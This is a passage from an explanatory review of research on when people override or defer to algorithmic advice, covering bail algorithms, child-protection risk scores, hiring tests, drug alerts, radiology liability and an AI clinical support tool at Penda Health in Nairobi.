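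Judges might still care more about some kinds of misconduct than others. Someone who is good at preventing violence but careless about missed hearings would look unskilled if both counted equally. Angelova and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for missed hearings, new arrests and violent arrests separately, with similar results. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. (They used the lowest cost in each category, so a murder counted as an assault. This version would give too little credit to a judge with a talent for preventing murders.)

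The less accurate judges don't seem to have been accepting more misconduct in exchange for fairness between racial groups, because the judges who did better on fairness also tended to be more accurate. About a third of the judges produced smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm did, among people equally likely to commit misconduct.

The researchers also grouped defendants by race, age, education or seriousness of charge, and compared judges with the algorithm within each group. If a judge seemed less skilled than the algorithm only because she was more lenient with young defendants, for example, most of that gap should disappear when young defendants are compared only with one another. In every group, at least 74% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

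These tests would miss a preference that cuts across the groups. A judge might release a single mother with a 20% risk of misconduct and detain a man with a 17% risk and no dependants, because jailing the mother would leave three children without a parent. The study would count this as a bad prediction, even if the judge agreed with both risk estimates. The judge would have broken the rule that only risk matters, but whether the decision was worse depends on whether that rule is a good one. The study can therefore show that most judges did their legal job worse than the algorithm would have, but not that every override it counts as a mistake came from misjudging the risk.

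### The Dane County trial

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced results less favourable to the algorithm. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases in which a judge chose between cash bail and release on a signature, with no deposit. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw scores and a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, the checklist Chicago's judges use. In the other half, the researchers calculated the recommendation but did not show it to the judge.

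The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in just over 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points but did not make decisions significantly more accurate. The judge was about as likely with the recommendation as without it to set bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble, or to release someone who was later arrested again.

The trial has missing outcomes too, since nobody knows how people given cash bail would have behaved without it. But randomisation lets researchers measure the change in needless bail without knowing the total. Suppose each half of the trial has 100 defendants. The number who would stay out of trouble if released is unknown, but on average it is the same in both halves. The researchers can count the defendants who went free and stayed out of trouble. If there are 60 without the recommendation and 55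 with it, then five more people received bail needlessly when the judge had the recommendation.

Comparing the judge with the algorithm alone is harder, because the algorithm did not decide any case in the trial by itself. Where the judge set bail and the algorithm would have released the defendant, the outcome of release is unknown, as in the table of 100 defendants. The researchers therefore calculated the best and worst results the algorithm could have had. Even allowing for this uncertainty, the algorithm would have set needless bail substantially more often than the judge, with no statistically significant reduction in the number of released people who were arrested again.

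Whether the judge or the algorithm did better overall depends on how bad needless bail is compared with releasing someone who is then rearrested. If needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad, the judge was clearly better. At lower ratios, the data don't show which was better, and the algorithm wasn't clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried. They also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an older language model, and it too would have set much more needless bail than the judge did.

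Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the judge the recommendation was worthwhile only when the scores were high and the checklist also warned of violence. Showing it in those cases would have lowered the overall error rate by only about one percentage point. These are interim results from about 40% of the people enrolled, so the full results could still show a benefit.

### Why both results can hold

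The two studies differ in what they compared and what they counted as a mistake.

| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | The city's own, updated with local data | Public Safety Assessment |
| Judge without the algorithm | Not studied | Studied in half of the cases |
| Harsh decision | Detention, including unpaid bail | Any cash bail, even if paid |
| Algorithm's cutoff | Moved to match each judge's release rate | Left as the county had set it |
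| Bad outcome in the main results | Missed hearing or new arrest | New arrest |

The cutoff for recommending cash bail probably matters a great deal. An algorithm can rank defendants better than a judge does and still make worse decisions if it recommends cash bail for too many of them. In Dane County, when the judge and the algorithm disagreed, the algorithm was usually harsher.

| | Bail set | Needless bail | Released and reoffended | Total mistakes |
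|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 20 | 12 | 17 | 29 |
| Algorithm, own cutoff | 40 | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| Algorithm, judge's rate | 20 | 10 | 15 | 25 |

The judge makes fewer mistakes than the algorithm at the algorithm's own cutoff, which is how the Dane County study compared them. If the algorithm picks only its 20 riskiest defendants, it makes fewer mistakes than the judge, and the mid-Atlantic study used this kind of comparison. The result also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If one new crime is as bad as three needless bail decisions, the algorithm does better than the judge even at its own cutoff, because it prevents seven more crimes while making 13 more needless bail decisions.

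The Dane County trial is better evidence on whether a court should start showing judges an algorithm's recommendation, or should follow it without overrides. The mid-Atlantic study is better evidence on whether judges can identify dangerous defendants as well as an algorithm can, but it doesn't show how those judges would have done without one. Judges in the two places may also differ in skill. About one in ten in the mid-Atlantic city did better than the algorithm, and a county with good judges has less to gain from one.

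### When the scores themselves were wrong

Researchers can also judge overrides by looking at advice they know was faulty. A software fault produced such advice in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff at the county's child-protection hotline decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016, a program has helped them by scoring each family from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will later be removed from home or be the subject of another report. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the program flags the case, and staff need a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

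For more than a year, the program sometimes read zeros where the records held other values, so it displayed the wrong score. Most errors were small, but some changed whether a case was flagged. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen.

The first version of the study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), found that staff often noticed when a family was at higher risk than its score suggested. When the score on screen was between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the families whose correct score was higher, but about 30% of the others. They seem to have picked the right families, because after an investigation the county offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

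Staff also rejected wrong flags more often than correct ones. They investigated 66% of all flagged cases, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake.

But the fault didn't affect families at random, so those with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in other ways. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova later revised the study to compare families with the same correct score and similar allegations. The odds of an investigation were about 70% higher when the score on screen was too low than when it was right. These families probably had problems that even the correct score didn't capture, since the county was also much more likely to find that they needed help. In any case, the low scores did not lead staff to overlook them.

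When the flag was wrong, however, the odds of an investigation were more than twice as high as in similar cases with no flag, and investigated families were less likely to turn out to need help. Only 41 cases had a wrong flag, so the researchers treat this as a hint of automation bias. It is compatible with the 57%, because staff may have been more sceptical of wrong flags than of correct ones and still have investigated some families only because of the flag. Declining to investigate a flagged family also meant asking a supervisor, and staff may have gone along with the flag to avoid that.

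Staff could correct the scores because they had better information. They had heard the call, and they could look up the family's history in the county's records, which were correct even when the program misread them. Many had also screened calls for years without any score. The researchers note that people who joined later might not do as well. The study ended in December 2017, too soon to test the drift thesis's prediction that staff lose this skill.

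This is a limited test of human judgment, because staff had to spot where a program had misread records that they could read themselves. They may be much worse at spotting bad predictions that the program makes from correct facts.

### Hiring managers who overruled a test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied overrides at 15 companies that hired for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or answering calls. The companies had started using an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked. The test seems to have helped, since people hired after its introduction stayed about 25% longer. Longer stays matter in these jobs because half of new workers leave within about three months and the first weeks are paid training.

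For each person a manager hired, the researchers counted one exception for every better-rated applicant who went without a job. They divided the number of exceptions by the most that the manager could have made with the same applicants. For example, suppose three applicants rated green and two rated yellow, the lower rating, apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. Two greens go without a job while a yellow is hired, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so the exception rate is one third. The average rate was 22%.

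Managers who made more exceptions had workers who left sooner. When the exception rate was one standard deviation higher, job tenure was 6% to 7% shorter, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when they had information the test didn't capture, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better workers.

Hiring has its own selective labels problem, because a company never learns how a rejected applicant would have done. But some applicants whom managers had passed over got a job at the same company a month or more later. Greens who had lost out to a red stayed 14% longer than the red did, and yellows who had lost out to a red stayed 12% longer. Greens who had lost out to a yellow stayed only about 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance. So the evidence against hiring reds over greens or yellows is strong,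 but in many cases choosing a yellow over a green may have done little harm.

Some of the exceptions may not have been overrides. The data don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after a green one turned down the job appears to have ignored the test. Hoffman and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging over many hiring rounds for each manager, and they found similar results when there were at least as many green applicants as jobs.

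At the companies with figures on output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive workers, so there is no sign that they were choosing people who worked faster even if they left sooner. These figures cover only about a quarter of hires.

The jobs were simple and people did them alone, so managers had little chance to notice qualities a test would miss. The managers also generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had few chances to learn which of their exceptions were mistakes.

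## When people ignore advice and when they defer to it

Hiring managers overruled a useful test, while hotline staff in Allegheny County may have followed some flags that were wrong. In experiments, researchers can push similar people toward ignoring advice or deferring to it by changing the errors a system makes or the way people work with it, so the difference may not be due to managers being stubborn and hotline staff being trusting.

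### Warnings and silence

A doctor can ignore an alert system's warnings and still trust it when it shows nothing. Joachim Meyer called these two kinds of trust compliance and reliance, terms that Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) explain in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*. Compliance means acting on a warning. Reliance, in this narrow sense, means taking no precautions as long as no warning appears. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, because they make warnings less believable, while missed dangers should reduce only reliance, because people can no longer assume that no warning means no danger.

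At the imaginary hospital whose software caught 19 of 20 dangerous prescriptions, fewer than 2% of alerts were for dangerous prescriptions, and only one of the 8,983 prescriptions that set off no alert was dangerous. A doctor there is right to doubt an alert and to trust the absence of one. But she would be unlikely to notice in her daily work if the software were much worse. If it caught only 10 of the 20 dangerous prescriptions, 99.9% of the prescriptions without an alert would still be safe.

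In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether the two kinds of trust are separate. They had 32 students follow a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was hard to read. The students had to press a key if the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 30-second trials. Some students had no help, while others had an automated voice that announced these failures, either perfectly or with 60% accuracy. One 60% version erred only by giving false alarms, and the other only by missing failures. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

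Misses by the aid reduced only reliance. Students whose aid missed failures watched the gauge more and followed the target less accurately. But when the aid signaled a failure, they reacted in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with the perfect aid.

False alarms made students less ready to act on the aid's alarms and less ready to rely on its silence. Students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to react to a real failure it had announced, compared with 0.91 seconds for students with no aid, apparently because they checked the gauge before believing the alarm. They also seem to have watched the gauge when the aid was silent, although it never missed a failure. Their errors in following the target were about twice as large as those of students with a perfect aid or no aid.

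This aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so students may have looked at the gauge early just to get ready for the next alarm. Dixon and colleagues doubt this, because preparation should have made the students faster. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an earlier study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, tracked pilots' eyes in a drone simulation and also found that false alarms drew attention to the gauges and away from other work.

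Wiczorek and colleagues found the same imbalance with an aid that made both kinds of error. Sixty students searched blurred grids of numbers for the digit 3. Before each grid, a red light indicated that it contained a 3, or a green light that it did not. In two groups, the green light was right 90% of the time. The group whose red light was right 95% of the time used the green light, but the group whose red light was right only 75% of the time ignored both lights. In the other two groups, the researchers varied the accuracy of the green light instead and found no detectable difference in how students responded to the red one. All four groups would have done better by simply following the lights.

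These students learned after every grid whether they had been right, so both false alarms and misses were easy to see. That makes it less likely that the imbalance arose because people notice false alarms more easily. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of missing something than of raising a false alarm, so any loss of trust leads them to start checking for themselves.

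Doctors who see hundreds of false alerts may still trust the software when it is silent, though by this logic they should stop. The students could check at a glance and got feedback within seconds, whereas a doctor would have to look up every pair of drugs herself and seldom finds out what the software missed. In the prescribing simulation by Lyell and colleagues, medical students trusted the software too much when it was silent, even though a false alert had appeared in the same task. But they had not spent years closing false alerts, and none of these experiments tested doctors who had.

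### Automation that performs steadily

People also check less when a system's performance doesn't vary. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system checked for malfunctions. The share of malfunctions the system detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system were much worse than the others at catching the malfunctions it missed.

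Some of the constant systems were consistently poor, so predictability seems to matter as well as accuracy. When a system's performance varies, people keep seeing that it can fail.

Checking a steady and accurate system less often can be sensible, as it was for the caseworker with the full queue. But people may keep checking less often after the system has become less accurate, for example because it now handles a different kind of case, and if they have stopped checking altogether, they won't notice the change.

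When participants in the 1993 study only had to monitor the system, they caught its failures very efficiently, whether or not its performance varied. The effect may therefore depend on having other work to do.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Seeing advice first can change how a person looks at a case. The Medical Republic's *Do AI doctors dream of electric patients?* describes a study in which doctors examined X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. The researchers thought that doctors who saw a diagnosis checked whether it was right instead of looking for evidence from scratch.

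Comparing two experiments suggests that people follow bad advice more when they see it before answering. Wrong ratings misled even the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study, who saw each rating next to the mammogram. The West Point cadets, who had to identify each aircraft before they got any advice, seldom switched their answer to match wrong advice. But the experiments differed in almost every other way, including how following advice was measured. A cadet whose first answer already matched the wrong advice did not count as following it.

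Experiments on under-use measure how much weight people give to advice, which requires people to make an estimate before they see the advice. If committing to an answer makes people reluctant to change it, these experiments will overstate how much people ignore advice in jobs where they see it straight away.

Timing may also help explain why doctors override drug alerts. Alerts usually appear after the doctor has chosen a drug and started to prescribe it, so following one means reversing a decision.

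People who answer before seeing advice can still be misled by it. In an experiment by Goddard and colleagues, clinicians wrote prescriptions for 20 invented cases, then saw advice and could change their answers. The advice improved 13.1% of the decisions, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP's Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019). But Lyell and colleagues note that it also led clinicians to replace correct answers with wrong ones. In Jones and colleagues' chatbot experiment, people who got no feedback often gave up even correct answers they had been confident about.

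### Confidence and the effort of checking

When advice is hard to check, some people accept it and others ignore it. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies, six of them in health care. It found automation bias even in single tasks, typically when people were making a diagnosis and the automated answer was hard to verify. Human-factors researchers had mostly believed that the bias occurs only when people do several tasks at once. However, few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control group.

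*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) examines three departments of a major American hospital that used AI tools to diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and assess bone age. The tools gave results without the reasoning behind them, so a radiologist who disagreed with a result could not tell whether the AI had made a mistake or found something she had overlooked. According to *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), radiologists in two of the three departments found it so burdensome to reconcile the results with their own conclusions that they left the AI out of their final judgments.

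Confidence probably explains why some people ignore advice and others defer to it. A radiologist who already has an answer can settle an unexplained disagreement by sticking to that answer, while someone with no firm view finds it easier to accept the advice. In the X-ray study that The Medical Republic describes, the physicians had less experience of the task than the radiologists and trusted the advice more. But the mammogram experiment showed that experienced people can defer to advice too.

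Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, found a similar pattern in a workplace. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, gave randomly chosen customer service workers an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis of each customer's problem and a solution. Workers could use, edit or ignore the drafts. The top fifth of workers by customer rating before the experiment used and followed the drafts less than their colleagues, and were more sceptical of them in a survey.

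Their scepticism seems to have been justified. The assistant improved customer ratings on average, and the weaker workers gained most. But it lowered ratings for the top fifth of workers and led more of their customers to come back with the same problem. Ni and colleagues think this happened because the assistant disrupted these workers' routines. Workers handle several chats at once, and when the best workers used the assistant, they spent more time away from each chat and replied more slowly.

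The evidence on workload is less clear. Lyell and colleagues made some prescribing tasks harder by raising the number of relevant facts from six to 17, and interrupted others with a dose calculation. Neither change affected how often students followed false alerts or missed errors when the software gave no alert. Students had the same drug reference in every task, so checking a single drug may have been about as easy in the hard tasks as in the simple ones.

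Busy people may do whatever takes less effort. Overriding most drug alerts is easier than accepting them, which means finding another drug. At the Allegheny County hotline, agreeing with a flag was easier because rejecting it required a supervisor's approval. If people do choose the easier option when busy, a heavier workload would increase overrides in the hospital and reduce them at the hotline, but these studies did not test that directly.

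### Blame for rejecting a warning

Fear of being sued gives radiologists a reason to follow an AI's warning even when they think it is wrong. Medicine@Brown (2025) reports on a study led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University, in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented malpractice cases. The radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain in one case and an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died in the other.

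Jurors were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing a problem if an AI had found it than if the AI had missed it too. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty". When both the radiologist and the AI had missed a brain bleed, half of the jurors sided with the patient, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The share fell to a third when jurors learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

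Suppose a radiologist is 98% sure that a spot flagged by an AI is harmless. If she dismisses the flag and is wrong, the patient's lawyer can show the jury that the software had warned her. If she orders another scan and it proves unnecessary, she is unlikely to be sued. She may therefore follow the flag to protect herself. Fear of a lawsuit gives her much less reason to accept the AI's negative results, so it should increase compliance with flags more than reliance on negative results. Kentucky's judges may have followed recommendations for a similar reason, to avoid blame if a release went wrong.

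However, the experiment measured jurors' opinions and didn't test how radiologists behave. Doctors override most drug-interaction alerts even though the software records each override, so fear of blame evidently isn't enough to make people follow warnings that are mostly false.

Jurors also care about how the radiologist used the AI. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, Bernstein and other researchers asked 282 people to act as jurors in a case where the AI had correctly flagged a brain scan but the radiologist saw no bleeding. These jurors were more likely to side with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, than if she had read it both before and after. Reading twice takes longer but could protect radiologists from liability. AJMC (2026) notes that the researchers don't know whether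 it would also do so when the AI misses something.

Legal liability can also make doctors less deferential. Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, models a doctor who can either quickly confirm an AI's diagnosis or make her own. Her own diagnosis is more accurate but takes more effort. She makes her own if

θ > (extra effort) / (*L* × (*h* − *q*))

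Here θ is the share of the cost of an error that she bears, *L* is that cost, *h* is her accuracy when she works alone, and *q* is her accuracy when she confirms the AI's answer. In Xiao's illustrative example, the extra effort is valued at 60, an error costs 2,000, and she is 95% accurate alone and 90% accurate when she confirms the AI's answer. Working alone reduces the average loss by 100, so it is worth the effort only if she bears more than 60% of the cost of an error. If the AI were as accurate as she is, the extra work would not be worthwhile even if she bore the full cost.

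The model and the mock trials lead to opposite conclusions because they involve different kinds of blame. In Xiao's model, the doctor is penalized for any error, so she has a reason to be accurate. In Bernstein's mock trials, jurors punish an error more if the AI had pointed it out, which gives a doctor a reason to follow the AI's warnings whether or not they are accurate.

### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

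Confident people may follow an AI more if it doesn't advise them on everything. Wolczynski and colleagues had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions, such as which credit card to choose. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's message and could then change their answer, but they never learned whether they had been right.

About half of the participants got advice from the AI on every decision. The others were told that it would advise only when its input would be useful, and for two decisions they saw only "No advice available". The researchers had actually picked those two at random. Everyone got advice on the last two decisions, which the researchers used to measure how often people switched to the AI's recommendation. Participants counted as experts if their ratings of their own financial skills were in about the top quarter.

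| | AI always gave advice | AI sometimes gave none |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts who switched to the advice | 38% | 53% |
| Others who switched to the advice | 73% | 68% |
| Mental effort reported by experts (1 to 5) | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Mental effort reported by others (1 to 5) | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The AI sometimes gave no advice, which affected the two groups differently, and that difference was statistically significant. The fall among the others could be due to chance.

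Among the experts, sometimes withholding advice seems mainly to have prevented a decline in how often they accepted it. When their first answer was wrong, experts who always got advice accepted it 57% of the time early in the experiment but only 41% later, although all of the advice was good and they had seen no proof of any mistake. Experts who sometimes got no advice went from 61% to 67%. The decline among those who always got advice was only marginally significant, but it is the opposite of what the drift thesis predicts.

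Wolczynski and colleagues think the experts got tired of constantly comparing the AI's advice with their own judgment. But they estimate that the reduction in mental effort explains only about 2 of the 15 percentage points of difference in acceptance. Experts may also have been irritated because the AI that always gave advice recommended a different option on two occasions, even to people who had already chosen a good one. The researchers found no sign that more disagreement led experts to accept less advice, but with only 115 experts they could easily have missed a modest effect.

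When alert software shows no alert, a doctor can't tell whether it found no danger or had no rule for that pair of drugs. In the second case, a notice that no advice is available might also help, by keeping her from assuming the drugs are safe together. This experiment doesn't show whether it would, because whether the AI gave advice didn't depend on how hard the decision was.

### Where drift is likely

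The drift thesis is too broad as a claim about advisory systems in general. It is more plausible when a system performs steadily, its answers are hard to check, and users see those answers before forming their own view. It is more plausible still if rejecting an answer takes more effort or brings more blame than accepting it. Drug-interaction alerts meet few of these conditions, since most are irrelevant and they appear after the doctor has chosen a drug.

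The thesis could still hold when a system gives no warning, even if it fails when the system gives one. Doctors clearly haven't let drug alerts make their decisions, but they may have stopped looking for interactions that the software doesn't flag. Override rates can't be used to check this, because they cover only the alerts that appeared.

If a hospital replaces its mostly false alerts with accurate ones, doctors will have more reason to follow the alerts and less reason to check them, so they could go from ignoring the alerts to deferring to them. It is hard to say how far this would go over years of use, because the sessions in the 1993 study lasted 30 minutes and the finance experiment took about 15.

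| Condition | Expected direction | Evidence | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many false alarms | People ignore warnings and may also distrust silence | Dixon and colleagues; Wiczorek and colleagues; hospital override rates | Strong for warnings; for silence, limited to laboratory tasks |
| Silence that is hard to check | People assume there is no danger | Lyell and colleagues | Moderate: a controlled simulation, but with students |
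| Steady performance alongside other work | People stop checking | Parasuraman and colleagues | Moderate: controlled, but short |
| Advice seen before forming a view | People defer more | Comparison of mammogram and aircraft experiments | Weak: the experiments differ in many ways |
| Hard-to-check advice, unsure user | People defer | Lyell and Coiera; Jones and colleagues | Moderate: few of the reviewed studies tested against a control group |
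| Hard-to-check advice, confident user | People ignore it | Lebovitz and colleagues; Ni and colleagues | Moderate: real workplaces, but confidence was not varied |
| Heavy workload | Unclear | Parasuraman and colleagues; Lyell and colleagues | Conflicting |
| Extra blame for rejecting a warning | People follow warnings defensively | Bernstein's mock trials | Good on jurors' views, weak on doctors' behaviour |
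| AI that sometimes gives no advice | Confident people follow it more, others perhaps less | Wolczynski and colleagues | Moderate: one preregistered experiment |

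## What happens when advice is made harder to ignore

When staff ignore good advice, an institution can filter out false alerts or push staff to follow the advice they already get. The gentlest ways to push them give them some control over the advice, and the most forceful take the decision away from them.

### Letting people adjust a forecast

In the 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion, people had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none of them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested a less restrictive choice in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. Participants predicted high school students' percentiles on a maths test from nine facts about each student. A statistical model made the same predictions, and the researchers told everyone that its average error was 17.5 percentiles.

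Most participants chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus. If they chose the model, some had to use its forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust them within a limit. With a limit of 2 percentiles, someone who saw a forecast of 60 could submit anything from 58 to 62. The table shows how many chose the model in a laboratory experiment with 288 people and an online one with 816.

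| Changes allowed | Chose the model (laboratory) | Chose the model (online) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Any change, to half of the forecasts | 73% | – |

The size of the limit made no detectable difference, and people adjusted forecasts by less than they were allowed to. Online participants who could move a forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 5 on average, and those who could move it by up to 2 moved it by 1.3. People who could adjust forecasts also made smaller errors and earned more, because more of them used the model.

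The effect seems to persist after people learn of the model's errors. In a third experiment, people used the model for ten forecasts, learned how they had done and then chose a method for ten more. Those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied and more likely to choose the model again.

People's adjustments often make an algorithm's forecasts worse, so a tight limit on them helps. But a tight limit also prevents people from using what they know. A change of 2 percentiles hardly matters when the model is off by 17.5, so these participants felt they had more control than they did. The shop manager who knew about the roadworks would need to change her forecast by far more than 2 percentiles.

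This remedy would help doctors little, because they can already reject an alert entirely. It is more useful where an organisation would otherwise make people choose between an algorithm and their own judgment. Even there, showing people the algorithm's forecast may be enough. In the laboratory experiment, one group saw every forecast from the model and could depart from it as much as they liked. Their own forecasts differed from the model's by about 8 percentiles on average, compared with 19 for people who did not see the model's forecasts.

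Researchers have tried many other remedies for aversion. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 effects from 32 experiments and found a small average benefit of 0.23 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, then in about 56% of random pairs, the person who got the remedy would be more favourable to the algorithm than the person who did not. Changing the setting in which people use the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55 standard deviations, or about 65% by the same calculation.

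Capogrosso and colleagues suggest telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, or describing the task in more objective terms. Neither would help anyone recognise a bad recommendation, so both could also increase the use of an algorithm that people should ignore.

### Coaching clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, found that good warnings were not enough to change what clinicians did. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year supervised internship. In 2024 Penda gave these clinicians a button they could press to get an AI's comments on their notes. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct comments.

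With the next version, AI Consult, clinicians no longer had to ask for advice. Whenever a clinician finished a section of the notes, OpenAI's GPT-4o checked it. A green tick meant no concerns, and a yellow bell meant there was advice she could open or ignore. If the problem was serious, a red window appeared. She had to acknowledge it before continuing, but she did not have to change anything.

Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan, and changing it was awkward. Penda relaxed the rules for red warnings about missing medical history because clinicians were getting too many of them.

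Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits after Penda gave the tool to about half of the clinicians, chosen in effect at random. For the other clinicians, the software ran without showing its warnings, so the researchers knew which ones those clinicians would have seen. The researchers measured the share of visits "left in red", meaning that at least one part of the notes still had a red warning at its final check.

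At first, the share left in red was 35% to 40% in both groups, so the red windows were changing very little. Penda reviewed the warnings, found them generally good and began a campaign to get clinicians to act on them. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained how they used the tool. Managers coached clinicians individually, and each clinician learned her left-in-red rate and her decile among her peers. The share left in red fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

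Physicians then rated a sample of the notes without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how many fewer errors they found when the clinician had it.

| Type of error | First month | During the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Medical history | 17% fewer | 32% fewer |
| Tests ordered | 14% fewer | 10% fewer |
| Diagnosis | 6% fewer | 16% fewer |
| Treatment | 4% fewer | 13% fewer |

The campaign may not explain all of the improvement. During the first month, Penda found that the software was responding too slowly to be useful and cut the average delay to under three seconds. Clinicians also had more practice by the time the campaign started. No group kept using the faster software without coaching, so the study cannot separate these causes. The estimates for treatment errors are also imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals from a 3% increase to an 11% reduction in the first month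 and from a 7% to an 18% reduction during the campaign.

Ranking clinicians by how many warnings they leave unresolved could also encourage them to obey wrong ones. The raters found treatment errors in 68% of the visits where the treatment was left in red, and in 34% of those where it was green. The colours were informative, but the raters found no error in about a third of the treatments left in red. The raters also often disagreed, and their kappa for treatment errors was only 0.22, far below the figures in the audits of drug alerts. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the AI's advice had actively caused harm. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

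The campaign did not work for everyone. The best tenth of clinicians cut their left-in-red rate from 20% to zero, but the rate among those who ignored the most warnings rose towards the end.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) measured patient outcomes in a later trial at Penda. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, this time with no added incentives to follow it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and being harmed by a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but this difference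 could easily have been due to chance.

The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, because the researchers had designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, said detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

A panel of Kenyan family doctors also reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the trial. They judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified. Clinicians had rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases, so they had followed it fully or partly in at least 484 of the unjustified decisions. Partial compliance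 accounted for more of these decisions than outright rejection did, which a count of overrides would not show.

The trial does not show that the tool needs coaching to work. It began four days after the earlier study ended, in largely the same clinics, so some of its clinicians had probably been through the campaign. Even without new incentives, clinicians with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan.

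Running the AI cost about 4 cents per patient, less than the roughly 15 cents the clinics saved on antibiotics. The 4 cents excludes the time of the colleagues and managers who did the coaching in the earlier study, which may well be the larger expense.

### Having a pharmacist follow up

Hospitals can also have a person check overrides and raise only the ones that matter with doctors. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that pharmacists at the Belgian hospital with the 14-day rule recommended a change for 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and doctors accepted 79.2% of those recommendations.

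The same doctors dismissed most of the software's warnings. They may respect pharmacists more, but the pharmacists had also filtered out the overrides that seemed harmless. At these rates, this filtering requires a pharmacist to review about 40 overrides for each one that leads to a change.

### Severity levels and required reasons

Alerts that differ visibly by severity may get more attention. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two American teaching hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. Only one displayed alerts differently according to severity. Across 71,350 alerts, doctors complied with 29% at that hospital and 10% at the other.

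Doctors complied with 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital where alerts had severity levels, and 34% at the other. The 100% isn't evidence of persuasion, because those alerts were hard stops, which doctors could not override. The moderately severe alerts are a better test because doctors could override them at both hospitals. They complied with 29% of these where alerts had levels and 10% where they did not. Nobody assigned the levels at random, however, so the hospitals could have differed in other ways. Severity levels can also mislead doctors if the ratings behind them are wrong, and the reference databases disagree about many drug pairs.

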